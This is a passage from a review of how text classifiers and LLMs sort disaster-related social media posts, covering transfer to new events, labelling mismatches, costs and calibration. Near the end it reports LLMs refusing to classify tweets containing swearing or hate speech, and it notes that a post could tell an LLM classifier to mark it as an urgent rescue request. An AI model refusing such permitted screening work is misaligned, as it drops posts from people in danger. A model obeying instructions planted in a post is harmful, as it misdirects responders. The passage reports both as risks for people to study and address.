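The model that did best on CrisisLex scored 25 points lower on CrisisNLP. Choosing another of the models compared would not have helped much, because all five kinds, including a convolutional network of the type common before BERT, scored between 0.681 and 0.698 on CrisisNLP after training on CrisisLex.

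Domain shift explains only part of this drop, because the collections also define their labels differently. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its merged data. A Spanish tweet reporting that the death toll from an earthquake in Japan had risen to 41 was labelled "not related" because the people who collected it were studying an earthquake in Ecuador. The model classified it as a disaster report, which counted as an error. No experiment on these collections separates the points lost to new events from those lost to different labelling rules, so the 25 points are an upper estimate of the effect of new events alone.

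### From Italy to Nepal

*NARMADA*, which presents a system for finding tweets about needs and available resources, tests classifiers on tweets from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal and the 2016 earthquake in central Italy, labelled by the same rules. When BERT was trained and tested on tweets from the same earthquake, its F1 was 0.823 for Nepal and 0.779 for Italy. When it was trained on the Italian tweets and tested on the Nepalese ones, its F1 was 0.110 for needs and 0.070 for available resources.

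Those two pairs of figures are not comparable, because the transfer test counted only the 100 tweets the model ranked highest, and the Nepal data contain 499 needs and 1,333 offers of resources. Even a perfect model could find at most 20% of the needs and 7.5% of the offers, which would give it F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.14. BERT scored about a third of the maximum for needs and half for offers.

Precision gives a fairer idea of how much performance dropped. When the Italian model was used in Nepal, 32 of the 100 tweets ranked highest as needs were real needs, and 50 of the 100 ranked highest as offers were real offers. Across the two lists, more than half of the tweets were false alarms. When a model was trained and tested on the same earthquake, the average precision for the two classes was 79%. The Italian model was still far better than picking at random, which would have turned up about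 one need in 100 tweets.

Results also depended on which disaster supplied the training data. *NARMADA* has a second classifier that sorts needs and offers into food, health, shelter and logistics. It scored 0.808 on Italy after training on Nepal, but only 0.522 on Nepal after training on Italy. Its developers explain that the Italian earthquake was milder and struck a richer region, so people asked for fewer kinds of help. The Nepal tweets covered most of what Italians mentioned, along with many needs that the Italian tweets left out. An agency that has trained its classifier on small local emergencies could have the same trouble in a catastrophe.

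### Why random splits flatter a model

Most published scores come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle all the tweets and set aside, say, a fifth for testing. If 1,000 tweets concern one hurricane, about 800 go into training and 200 into the test. The model can then learn that a certain hashtag, street or death toll goes with a certain label, which helps on the 200 test tweets but not in the next hurricane. Removing near-copies, as Alam and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because two differently worded tweets can still name the same street.

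Seeberger and colleagues looked for this effect inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on BERT's internal numbers for a small sample of tweets. For events in the training data, the classifier predicted the type of information in a tweet better with numbers from ordinary BERT than with numbers from a version designed to ignore names and hashtags. For new events, it did worse with ordinary BERT, which had apparently given too much weight to details specific to one event.

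A fairer test keeps whole events apart, so that every tweet about a given disaster is either in the training data or in the test data. A stricter one also puts the events in order of date, since an agency can only train on the past. The clearest comparison of date splits with random splits concerns rumours, not disaster reports. *It's about Time* (2023) ran both on four collections of rumour posts:

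| Collection | Test posts | Errors with a random split | Errors with a date split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 1,161 | 150 | 301 |
| Weibo | 933 | 65 | 99 |
| Twitter 15 | 148 | 12 | 63 |
| Twitter 16 | 82 | 5 | 34 |

Errors rose by half on Weibo, doubled on PHEME and rose more than fivefold on the two small collections. Classifiers did about as badly on date splits that kept the share of each class the same in training and test data, so the increase in errors did not come simply from a change in how common each class was.

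Researchers still use random splits. Jiang and Radenkovic used CrisisBench's standard split in October 2026 and checked that no tweet text appeared in both the training and test files, but that check doesn't show whether the same disasters appear in both. They also found that a model trained only on tropical cyclones did modestly better on cyclone tweets than a general model. All the cyclone tweets come from nine storms, and the split does not separate events. The cyclone model had therefore almost certainly trained on the storms it was tested on, and the result could be different for a new storm.

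The Kaggle competition has the same weakness. BERT's score of 0.84 comes from test tweets collected with the same searches as the training tweets, largely from the same few weeks of 2015. The files don't list events or dates, so splitting the tweets by disaster takes extra work, but a researcher could easily hold out whole search words. They could train on every tweet except those found with "wreckage", "aftershock" and 20 other words, then test on the tweets left out. That score would be a better measure of how the model handles an unfamiliar disaster word.

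### When the type of disaster is new

Wiegmann, Kersten and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Detection Models for Disaster-Related Tweets*, tested how well classifiers work on disasters they weren't trained on. They gathered tweets from 46 disasters of nine types and mixed them with equal numbers of ordinary tweets. They trained a model on one or two disasters of a single type and tested it on others. With BERT, the average F1 was 0.690 on new disasters of the same type and 0.415 on disasters of other types.

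The second figure, an F1 of 0.415, is lower than the 0.67 a program would get by flagging every tweet, given equal numbers of disaster tweets and ordinary tweets. BERT scored lower because it missed most of the disaster tweets. It wrongly flagged only about 4% of ordinary tweets, which together with its F1 implies a recall of roughly 27%. An agency would probably not notice that a classifier was missing most reports of an unfamiliar kind of disaster, because with few false alarms it would seem to be working well.

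Sánchez and colleagues, who also tested on events left out of training, got more hopeful results with English tweets. Their best classifier for earthquake tweets trained only on floods and explosions had an F1 of 0.89, while the best one trained on other earthquakes scored 0.84. For floods, training on the same type of disaster worked better, with an F1 of 0.90 compared with 0.87 after training on other types.

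The amount and variety of training data probably explain much of the disagreement. Wiegmann and colleagues used 1,500 disaster tweets and 1,500 ordinary ones from each training disaster. Sánchez and colleagues had about 36,000 training tweets on floods and explosions but only 11,000 on earthquakes, so their earthquake result may reflect the amount of data more than the type of disaster. A model trained on several types of disaster may also learn what they have in common, such as deaths, damage and appeals for help, while one trained only on earthquakes can rely on words specific to earthquakes.

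Sorting reports into categories is harder to transfer than finding them. Barriere and Jacquet (2021), in *How does a Pre-Trained Transformer Integrate Contextual Keywords?*, fine-tuned BERT on CrisisBench's 11 humanitarian categories. It sorted 87.5% of tweets correctly with the standard split, and 65.4% when they held out one type of disaster at a time. The loss varied widely by type:

| Type held out | Accuracy with the standard split | Accuracy with the type held out |
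|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Explosion | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| Disease | 95.7% | 70.7% |
| Earthquake | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| Building collapse | 88.8% | 24.4% |

Bombings and explosions resemble each other, so training on one may have helped the model recognize the other. Nothing in the training data seems to have helped it recognize building collapses in the same way.

### Other languages and regions

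About 94% of the tweets in CrisisBench are in English. Sánchez and colleagues' merged collection of 164,625 tweets has only 502 in Tagalog and 111 in Indonesian, although the Philippines and Indonesia have frequent disasters. Collection methods contribute to this imbalance. The *NARMADA* data consist of English tweets found by searching for "nepal quake" and "italy quake", so they exclude tweets written in Nepali or Italian.

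Sánchez and colleagues tested whether English training data can make up for missing labels in other languages. One main approach was to translate every tweet into English with Google's service and then use English BERT. The other was to use XLM-R, which Facebook's researchers pre-trained on 100 languages. In both cases they left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on the numbers it produced.

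For Spanish tweets about earthquakes, translation with BERT gave these F1 scores:

| Training tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Spanish, earthquakes | 0.83 |
| English, earthquakes | 0.83 |
| English, floods and explosions | 0.86 |
| English and Spanish, all three types | 0.86 |

English tweets could therefore replace Spanish ones without any loss. Training on English tweets about other types of disaster gave an average score of about 0.80 across Spanish and Italian with either approach. But the choice of model could matter a great deal in a particular case. When trained on English flood tweets and tested on Italian ones, XLM-R scored 0.83 and a multilingual version of BERT scored 0.53.

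These results cover the easiest task, separating related from unrelated tweets, in two languages that translation software handles well. They are weak evidence about Nepali or Haitian Creole. Sánchez and colleagues also translated unrelated English tweets and added them to some test sets, because the original collections had few unrelated tweets in Spanish or Italian. Those tweets may have been easier to reject than the unrelated posts that turn up in a real search.

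### Old tweets and closed platforms

Parts of the collections have disappeared over time. Researchers have often shared only the tweets' identification numbers, so later users have to download the text from Twitter, where deleted tweets are no longer available. By 2016, three to four years after the events, *Semi-supervised Discovery of Informative Tweets During the Emerging Disasters* could obtain only 70% of the 60,000 labelled tweets in CrisisLexT6. In 2019, *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* used 90,000 of about 150,000 labelled tweets from another collection, partly because some were no longer available. Two teams that download the same collection in different years may therefore be testing on different tweets. The losses may not be random, since people who posted their address to ask for rescue may well delete the post once they are safe.

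Changes to the access rules of Twitter, now X, have also made collecting new tweets increasingly restricted and expensive, according to *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026). CrisisBench ends in 2017 and HumAID in 2019, so neither can supply training posts from X under its present name and rules. The people who post there, the length of their posts and the hashtags they use may all have changed since. Both collections consist entirely of tweets, so scores on them are also a poor guide to how well a model will classify posts on Facebook or Telegram.

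Delos Reyes and colleagues propose artificial tweets as a substitute. A small language model receives a place and a level of damage and writes a tweet to match. A program then checks that the place name appears, that the wording differs enough from tweets already accepted, and that the damage level agrees with that of the most similar real tweets. If a tweet fails, the model receives the reason and writes another. The real tweets came from six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021.

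This method can produce examples for places that have no labelled tweets, which would help test whether a classifier depends on familiar names. It is less likely to produce new ways of describing damage. The check compares each artificial tweet with real ones from past earthquakes, so a description unlike any of those could get the wrong damage level and be rejected. Measuring performance on current posts still requires a sample of current posts.

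### Training on many disasters

Pooling training data is the simplest remedy. In the CrisisBench tests, a model trained on all eight collections scored 0.825 on CrisisNLP, compared with 0.698 for the model trained on CrisisLex alone. Most of that gain comes from the CrisisNLP tweets in the pooled training data. The model trained only on CrisisNLP scored 0.833, so one model can serve several collections with almost no loss. This result doesn't show that pooling prepares a model for a new disaster.

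Tests that use different events for training and testing are better evidence, and they also favour training on several types of disaster. In experiments by Wiegmann and colleagues, BERT models trained this way averaged 0.776, compared with 0.690 for models trained on one type and tested on new disasters of that type. The best single-type models beat the pooled model on disease outbreaks, earthquakes and hurricanes, but by at most 0.046. An agency rarely knows which type of disaster will come next, so a pooled model is the safer choice to have ready.

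### Telling the model what kind of disaster it is

Once a disaster has begun, the operator knows its type and can add it to each post. Alam and colleagues put a word such as "flood" in front of every tweet. On the 11 humanitarian categories, this raised the weighted F1 of a convolutional network from 0.829 to 0.842. BERT's score rose only from 0.860 to 0.865, and they concluded that the method did not help BERT.

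Barriere and Jacquet thought the problem was how the word was added. BERT can take two sentences as input and keep track of which words belong to each, so they gave it the type as one sentence and the tweet as the other. This raised the weighted F1 from 0.875 to 0.883, and two other models gained about half a point each. Even without the type, their BERT scored 1.5 points higher than that of Alam and colleagues. They attributed this larger gain to a lower learning rate and more passes through the data.

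Part of the gain also comes from memorising how common each label is for each disaster type. In CrisisBench, for example, every landslide and volcano tweet in the training data is labelled "not humanitarian", so the word "volcano" is enough to predict the label. When Barriere and Jacquet held out whole disaster types, giving the classifier the type still raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.6% overall, with a gain of nearly 20 points for building collapses and a loss of 11 for disease.

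### Hiding the names

Another approach is to stop the model from relying on details of past events. Seeberger and colleagues used software to find the names, hashtags and numbers in each training tweet and randomly replaced most of them with blanks, so the model had to learn more from the remaining words.

Their full method adds two parts. One is a small side network that receives only the names, hashtags and numbers and tries to predict the label from them. During training, the prediction is

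ŷ = (1 − α) × ŷ(main) + α × ŷ(side)

with α set to 0.1. The side network takes over some of what the names alone can predict, so the main model has less reason to learn it. The researchers remove the side network before using the classifier on a new event. The other addition is a separate attention calculation for each type of disaster, so that common types don't dominate. The operator has to tell the model which type applies.

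They tested the methods on events that were all absent from the training data. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | HumAID | CrisisLexT26 | NIST track |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.686 | 0.518 | 0.504 |
| BERT with reversed event training | 0.694 | 0.520 | 0.511 |
| BERT with names hidden | 0.691 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
| Full method | 0.707 | 0.563 | 0.541 |

"Reversed event training", a technique from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, discourages a model from recognising the event. They found that it worked within one type of disaster but not across several. When they mixed floods and typhoons, BERT's F1 for critical tweets was 0.358 with or without it. The 2025 results are similar, with gains of less than one point on mixed data.

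Hiding the names takes little effort and gained 0.5 to 2.5 points, so it is worth trying before anything more complicated. The full method gained 2.1 to 4.4 points but still scored only 0.54 to 0.56 on two of the three collections. Most of the difficulty of a new disaster evidently comes from something other than the names.

### Learning from the disaster under way

An agency can also use posts from the new disaster itself. *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* tested a method that needs as few as ten. A neural network first learns from hundreds of past events to turn tweets into lists of numbers, so that tweets about the same event end up close together. When a new event occurs, an operator picks a few tweets about it. The program averages their numbers into a "prototype" and accepts any new tweet that is close enough to it, with no further training.

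With ten examples, the F1 was about 0.9 for separating one event's tweets from random others. With one example, only a version that needs no counterexamples did better than chance. The ten-example test was fairly easy because many of the other tweets came from a general collection of everyday posts. Telling one disaster from another was harder. The method also identifies only whether a tweet belongs to an event, and most agencies need to know more than that, since a tweet can belong to an event without being useful to a responder.

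Unlabelled posts can help too, since thousands arrive before anyone has labelled one. Typically, a model labels the posts it is most confident about, and those become extra training data. *CrisisMatch* (2023) combines a few labelled tweets with many unlabelled ones, and also trains a model on other disasters and tests it on floods. It leaves out three of the ten categories because they had too few tweets for a reliable test. In *Cross-disaster Domain Adaptation Using Co-training Variants*, Caragea and Caragea study a version in which two models label posts for each other. Every test disaster in their experiments happened after the one used for training. The main danger of all these methods is that a model's confident mistakes go back into the training data as if they were correct labels.

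Labelling a few posts from the new disaster by hand can reduce this problem. *NARMADA*'s resource classifier, trained on tweets from Italy, had an F1 score of 0.522 on tweets from Nepal. Adding 5% of the labelled Nepal tweets to its training raised the score to 0.680, about halfway to the 0.843 it reached when trained on Nepal itself. If the 5% refers to the tweets about needs and offers, that is only about 90 tweets.

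However, an older method that uses no labelled tweets did just as well on Nepal, with an F1 of 0.685. It looks for grammatical patterns such as "donate" followed by a noun, and compares the noun with lists of relief supplies from the United Nations and other bodies. On Italy it scored 0.516, far below the 0.808 of the classifier trained on Nepal. Without labelled tweets from the new event, the developers would not have known which method to trust. An agency that labels a few hundred posts in the first hours should therefore keep some of them out of training and use them as a test.

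## Do large language models make fewer mistakes?

In most published tests, LLMs make slightly more mistakes than smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled tweets, but they can classify posts about a new disaster before anyone has labelled any. Most of these tests used LLMs from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old, and few researchers have tried newer ones on disaster posts.

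### Classifying from a written definition

To use an LLM as a classifier, an operator writes a prompt containing the question, a definition of each class, the post and the answer format. The LLM turns the prompt into tokens, passes them through attention layers and writes its answer one token at a time. Its weights don't change, so it doesn't learn from the posts it classifies.

McDaniel and colleagues gave the same prompt to three LLMs from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to answer true or false to the question "Does the tweet contain information pertinent to a humanitarian event or natural disaster?" They also had to rank 16 categories of humanitarian information, defined in the prompt, and assign them probabilities.

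A fine-tuned BERT learns what counts as a disaster from labels rather than a definition, so it also picks up the labellers' habits. After training on the Kaggle data, it will tend to flag tweets about Hiroshima because CrowdFlower's workers labelled such tweets as disasters. An LLM has only the wording of the prompt to go on. The headline "Man shot before Brighton home set ablaze" is labelled 1 (disaster) in the Kaggle data, but an LLM could reasonably classify a shooting and a house fire as neither a humanitarian event nor a natural disaster. The test would count that answer as a missed report.

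The same property makes an LLM easier to adjust. An agency that doesn't want posts about disaster anniversaries can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need relabelled examples.

### The CrisisBench results

On the whole of CrisisBench, GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.883 for a RoBERTa model that Alam and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same collection. That is roughly 17 mistakes in every 100 tweets against 12. The other two LLMs scored 0.814 and 0.808. All three did much worse on the part of CrisisBench that comes from "Disasters on Social Media", the source of the Kaggle data:

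| LLM (tested in 2024) | F1 for informative tweets, all of CrisisBench | F1 for informative tweets, Kaggle source set | Estimated precision, Kaggle source set | Estimated recall, Kaggle source set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.836 | 0.617 | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.644 | 89% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.855 | 0.731 | 78% | 69% |

A program that flagged every tweet in the Kaggle source set would get an F1 of 0.56, so the first two scores are poor.

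McDaniel and colleagues did not publish precision and recall, but their scores are enough to estimate them. For either class, the number of correct answers follows from its F1 and the total number of errors *E*:

correct answers = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

GPT-4o's F1 was 0.644 for informative tweets and 0.844 for the others, working back from the average of the two classes. About 39% of the tweets are informative, so these scores correspond to about 217 errors per 1,000 tweets, of which roughly 194 were missed informative tweets and only 23 were false alarms.

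The Kaggle source set is full of jokes and metaphors, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged only about 4% of the tweets labelled irrelevant, so it must have rejected nearly all of the figurative ones. But its overall accuracy was about 78%, below the 84% that BERT reaches on the competition's test tweets and about the same as word counting. However, GPT-4o was tested on CrisisBench, which leaves out the near-copies that make the competition easier.

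### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

A low score can mean that an LLM misunderstood the tweets, or that the labels follow a different rule from the prompt. McDaniel and colleagues' blind rereading of "affected individual" tweets suggested that the labels were the cause. They also reread tweets from two more categories blind, again 75 from each, and judged every tweet by the definition in the prompt.

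| Category | Official label matched the researchers | Claude matched the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Affected individual | 29% | 76% |
| Disease-related | 65% | 75% |
| Caution and advice | 61% | 48% |

The first row strongly supports the idea of a mismatch. The third row is evidence of model error, because Claude did worse than the official labels and agreed with the researchers on fewer than half the tweets. The gap in the second row is only seven tweets. The check also favours the LLM, because the researchers judged the tweets by the definitions given to Claude, not those the original labellers used.

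Although none of the relabelled categories directly tests the Kaggle source set, the errors there suggest a mismatch between the labels and the models' criteria for a disaster. A model confused by figurative language should raise many false alarms, but GPT-4o and Claude mostly missed tweets labelled as disasters. Many tweets with that label concern car crashes, house fires or old events. A better test would give the LLM CrowdFlower's own question, whether the tweet "referred to a disaster event", but nobody appears to have published one.

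GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.950 on CrisisNLP tweets labelled by paid workers and 0.645 on those labelled by volunteers. The share of informative tweets probably explains more of this gap than data quality, which McDaniel and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. Their scores imply that about 89% of the first group is informative but only about a third of the second. Flagging every tweet as informative would therefore score 0.94 on the first group and about 0.51 on the second, so GPT-4o improved on that baseline more for the volunteers' tweets.

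### Nineteen disasters and an ambiguous category

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six LLMs on 15,160 HumAID test tweets from 19 disasters. The prompt listed HumAID's category definitions. GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.762, followed by GPT-4 with 0.750. The best open model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.628. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had earlier scored 0.78 on HumAID, but the LLMs probably had an easier test, because the 2024 study left out the vague category "other relevant information".

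The three GPT models were weakest on floods, scoring 0.55 to 0.70, and strongest on earthquakes, scoring 0.63 to 0.76. This doesn't necessarily mean that flood posts are harder to understand, because only four of the disasters were floods, and human labellers agreed least on tweets about the Sri Lanka floods. Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, also found low scores on the 2018 Kerala floods and suggested another cause. About 54% of the Kerala training tweets concern rescue, volunteering or donations, so other categories have few examples, and a few mistakes in a rare category can pull down the macro-F1.

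GPT-4o classed 24% of the tweets labelled "requests or urgent needs" as "rescue, volunteering or donation effort". Imran and colleagues read a sample of these errors and found that the model often confused general calls for volunteers and donations with relief work already under way. The definitions make the two categories easy to confuse. The first includes needs for money and the second includes any donation effort, so an appeal for money after a flood fits both.

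Adding ten examples of each category to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's macro-F1 slightly, to 0.737, and lowered Mistral's to 0.521. Imran and colleagues suggest that posts in the same category vary too much for a few examples to represent them well.

They also looked for features of a tweet that made errors more likely. GPT-4o was slightly worse on longer tweets. For tweets with no hashtags, numbers, typos or other special features, their statistical model estimates that it has about an 81% chance of a correct answer at 100 characters and 77% at 250. Typos seemed to lower accuracy too, but this could be chance. Mistral often took "severe earthquake" or "category 5 hurricane" in a warning as a sign of damage. Similar surface cues mislead BERT. All six models did better on tweets from English-speaking countries than on English tweets from elsewhere.

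### Small models that run on a laptop

In their 2026 laptop tests, Molek and colleagues used seven open models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. They based their prompt on the instructions given to HumAID's human labellers, which should reduce any mismatch between the prompt and the labels.

Alibaba's Qwen3 was the most accurate in nine of the ten categories. Its F1 was 0.894 for injured or dead people but only 0.394 for urgent requests. Gemma 2, the smallest model, found 82% of the urgent requests with a precision of 9%, so for every 100 real requests it would also flag about 830 other tweets. That precision is better than picking tweets at random, since only about 3% of HumAID tweets are urgent requests, but few teams could read that many false alarms. Even with the labellers' own instructions, the small models were not reliable on the category that matters most to rescuers.

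Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, got a similar result with Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Given only instructions, the model found 68% of urgent requests, but just 10% of the tweets it labelled as urgent requests were urgent requests. It put only 42% of all tweets in the right category.

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 53,531 labelled tweets with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

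new weights = original weights + B × A

The method trains two narrow matrices, B and A, which together hold only about 2% as many numbers as the full model, so one graphics card is enough. Accuracy rose to 80%, and the F1 score for urgent requests rose from about 0.18 to 0.62. A version that used half the memory lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. *Large Language Models in Crisis Informatics for Zero and Few-Shot Classification* (Sánchez, Abeliuk and Poblete, 2025) also found that fine-tuned open LLMs performed nearly as well as ordinary supervised classifiers.

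Adding five or ten hand-picked examples to the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy to 33%, while randomly selected examples raised it to 51% and examples chosen for their similarity to each new tweet raised it to 64%. After fine-tuning, adding similar tweets to the prompt reduced accuracy by up to two points. The retrieved tweets were often about the same type of disaster but had a different label, such as damage instead of casualties.

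Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The tweet "Not water, not electricity. This earthquake has hit us horrible" is labeled "not humanitarian", but GPT-4 classed it as infrastructure damage. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 300 tweets from the pairs of categories that the fine-tuned Llama confused most, and it agreed with the official label on only 22%. They conclude that the categories are ambiguous. The figure is low partly because they chose tweets on which Llama had already disagreed with the label, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's accuracy in general.

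### How much detail do the posts contain?

Finding the right category is only the first step for a responder. Molek and colleagues also had GPT-4o check tweets in three categories for six useful details, such as the location and the number of people affected. They then tested how well the small models could pick out the tweets with at least four:

| Category | Tweets | No useful detail | Four or more details | Forwarded by Gemma 3 | Of those, four or more details |
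|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or urgent needs | 1,651 | 410 | 18 | 97 | 16 |
| Injured or dead people | 4,236 | 160 | 382 | 2,017 | 355 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | 6,045 | 899 | 377 | 1,241 | 301 |

Someone who read only the 97 forwarded requests would find nearly all the detailed ones and skip 94% of the category. Filtering saves less reading for injuries, where Gemma 3 forwarded almost half the tweets.

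The second test used the human labels, so every tweet was already in the right category. In a real pipeline, errors from the first step would carry over to the second. If Gemma 2 found 82% of the requests and Gemma 3 then kept 89% of the detailed ones, the pipeline would keep about 73% of the detailed requests, or 13 of the 18, assuming that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Many irrelevant tweets would also reach the second step, and the tests don't show how Gemma 3 would score them.

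### Newer models and figurative posts

No one appears to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on the Kaggle data, CrisisBench or HumAID. In the closest comparison, published in May 2026, Ativo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on HumAID. GPT-4o did best, although GPT-5.1 is more than a year newer. The researchers did not publish the other models' scores, so the size of GPT-4o's lead is unknown.

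This result is less surprising if labelling habits limit the scores, because a more capable model is no better at guessing how a crowd worker would separate "other relevant information" from "not humanitarian". GPT-4o's F1 was 0.885 for injured or dead people but 0.276 for "other relevant information". The prompt's wording made almost no difference, with three prompts of varying detail scoring between 0.601 and 0.613.

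*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a March 2026 guide for political scientists, found the same contrast in sorting attacks by type. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 on bombings and explosions, level with the fine-tuned models. On the category "Unknown", Gemini scored 0.07 and two other LLMs scored 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. The fine-tuned models had learned in training how human coders used "Unknown", which the LLMs could not infer from the name.

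Direct evidence on figurative disaster posts is also missing, and studies of related tasks have conflicting results. According to *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), LLMs have particular trouble with idioms that the context shows are meant literally. Mixtral, the best model on literal uses, got between 60% and 81% of them right, depending on how widely used the language was. If this carries over to disaster posts, an LLM might mistake a real report that "everything is on fire here" for a complaint about work.

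*SarcasTraps* (2026), a study of hate speech in Turkish, suggests the opposite risk. It found that fine-tuned models often missed sarcastic hostility, whereas LLMs tended to classify harmless sarcasm as hateful. An LLM with the same tendency would raise false alarms over jokes about disasters. GPT-4o's low false-alarm rate on the Kaggle source set is some evidence against this risk, but it comes from one older model.

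Fine-tuned models still have an advantage in some tests of tone. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), a version of DistilBERT trained to detect sarcasm beat four LLMs by more than 20 points on posts that mix Hindi and English. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models did better than every zero-shot set-up tested at sorting Reddit users' responses to misinformation. *EMODIS* (2025) tested models on sentences containing an emoji, placing each sentence in two different contexts. Even the strongest models often failed to separate literal from figurative meanings when they had to infer the writer's intention.

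Human disagreement limits what these tests can show. In *Few-Shot Prompting, Full-Scale Confusion*, Bago and Bakarić had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label humour in 6,000 Croatian tweets. The models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.28 and 0.27), but the two models agreed with each other much more (0.63). Checking one LLM's labels against another's may therefore be a weak test, because both can make the same mistake.

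Testing a current model on all 3,263 test tweets in the Kaggle data would cost about $9 at the price Ativo and colleagues paid for GPT-4o. The result would need careful interpretation, because the labels have been public for years and the model's training text may have included them.

### Using an LLM to train a smaller one

An agency can use an LLM to label training data instead of screening every post with it. Ativo and colleagues tested this on ten HumAID disasters. Their most accurate method when labels were scarce works in three steps:

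1. People label a few tweets from the new disaster in each category.
2. GPT-4o labels thousands of other tweets from the same disaster.
3. Two copies of BERTweet train on both sets of labels and on each other's predictions. Using two models makes it less likely that one will keep reinforcing its own mistakes.

The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the ten disasters. "Self-training" is an older method in which a small model labels extra tweets for itself.

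| Human labels per category | BERTweet, human labels only | Self-training | Co-training with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.448 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.548 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.606 | 0.655 | 0.645 |

With five labels per category, or at most 50 tweets in all, the small model came close to GPT-4o's score of 0.641. The same co-training without GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.396, so most of the gain came from those labels. With 50 labels per category, self-training did slightly better and needed no LLM. BERTweet trained on every human label, an average of about 4,400 tweets per disaster, scored 0.678.

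An agency in the first hours of a disaster would probably get worse results than these figures suggest. The researchers used unlabelled tweets from the whole of each event, but the agency would have only the earliest ones. The researchers also tuned the models' settings, apparently on a separate set of 224 to 954 labelled tweets per disaster, which a team with only 50 labels would not have.

The small model produces a probability for each category, so an operator can set a threshold. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when its stated probability is 80%. Ativo and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

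ECE = sum over groups of (group size / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

With five labels per category, the co-trained model had a calibration error of 0.174, meaning its confidence was off by about 17 percentage points on average. With 50 labels, the error was 0.108. Another method, which filters out doubtful labels and blends training examples, had an error as low as 0.057 but a worse F1 score when labels were scarce. An agency that relies heavily on confidence thresholds might accept the lower F1 score in exchange for better calibration.

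LLMs can be overconfident too. The fine-tuned Llama in the study by Han and colleagues averaged about 97% confidence on its wrong answers, less than two percentage points below its average on the right ones. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove many mistakes would therefore also remove many correct answers.

### Refusals, broken output and cost

A fine-tuned BERT classifier always returns two probabilities. An LLM returns text, which creates new ways to lose a post.

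A large language model may refuse to answer. The models McDaniel and colleagues tested sometimes declined to classify tweets containing pornography, hate speech or foul language. *DisasterQA* (2024), a test of multiple-choice questions on disaster response, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash left an average of 37.6 questions unanswered. The paper excluded those questions from the model's accuracy score. People trapped in a building may well swear in their posts, so a screening program should send refused posts to a person instead of discarding them.

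An LLM may also answer in the wrong form. Han and colleagues found that loosely worded prompts produced explanations, hashtags or categories that were not on the list. They responded by listing every allowed label, requiring a fixed format and forbidding explanations. GPT-4o mini still invented some labels in tests by Ativo and colleagues. When the output was invalid, McDaniel and colleagues resubmitted the prompt up to three times before dropping the tweet. Refusals and failures together removed only about ten tweets per model, too few to affect the scores, but a program handling millions of posts would lose many more.

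The model can also confuse the post with its instructions, because both are text in the same prompt. McDaniel and colleagues placed each tweet after a short general instruction and before the true-or-false question and the category definitions. In a few cases, the LLM treated the tweet as part of the instructions and replied that it had found no tweet to classify. The researchers suggest marking the post's boundaries more clearly, perhaps with a special token. Somebody could also exploit this weakness by writing a post that tells the model to mark it as an urgent rescue request, and clearer boundaries may not stop every attempt.

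Cost depends on how many posts reach the LLM. Ativo and colleagues paid $17.83 to classify 6,463 tweets with GPT-4o, or about 0.28 cents each, through a discounted service that doesn't return results immediately. At that price, the 6.4 million tweets that AIDR collected by keyword during Hurricane Harvey would cost about $17,600 to classify, and the 97,034 left after filtering and removing near-copies would cost about $270. Han and colleagues paid more per tweet for GPT-4, about $3.50 for 300 tweets, and the job took nine minutes. At that speed, the 97,034 Harvey tweets would take about two days, unless the operator could run many requests at once. Ativo and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o label training tweets and then running a small model costs about $36 per disaster. The small model can then screen more posts at no further LLM cost.

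Companies also retire models. Ativo and colleagues could not repeat the GPT-4 test by Imran and colleagues because OpenAI no longer offered that version. An agency that has measured a commercial model's errors may have to measure them again when the company replaces the model. The agency can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but the small open models tested so far make more mistakes without fine-tuning.

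## Can a text classifier tell a true report from a false one?

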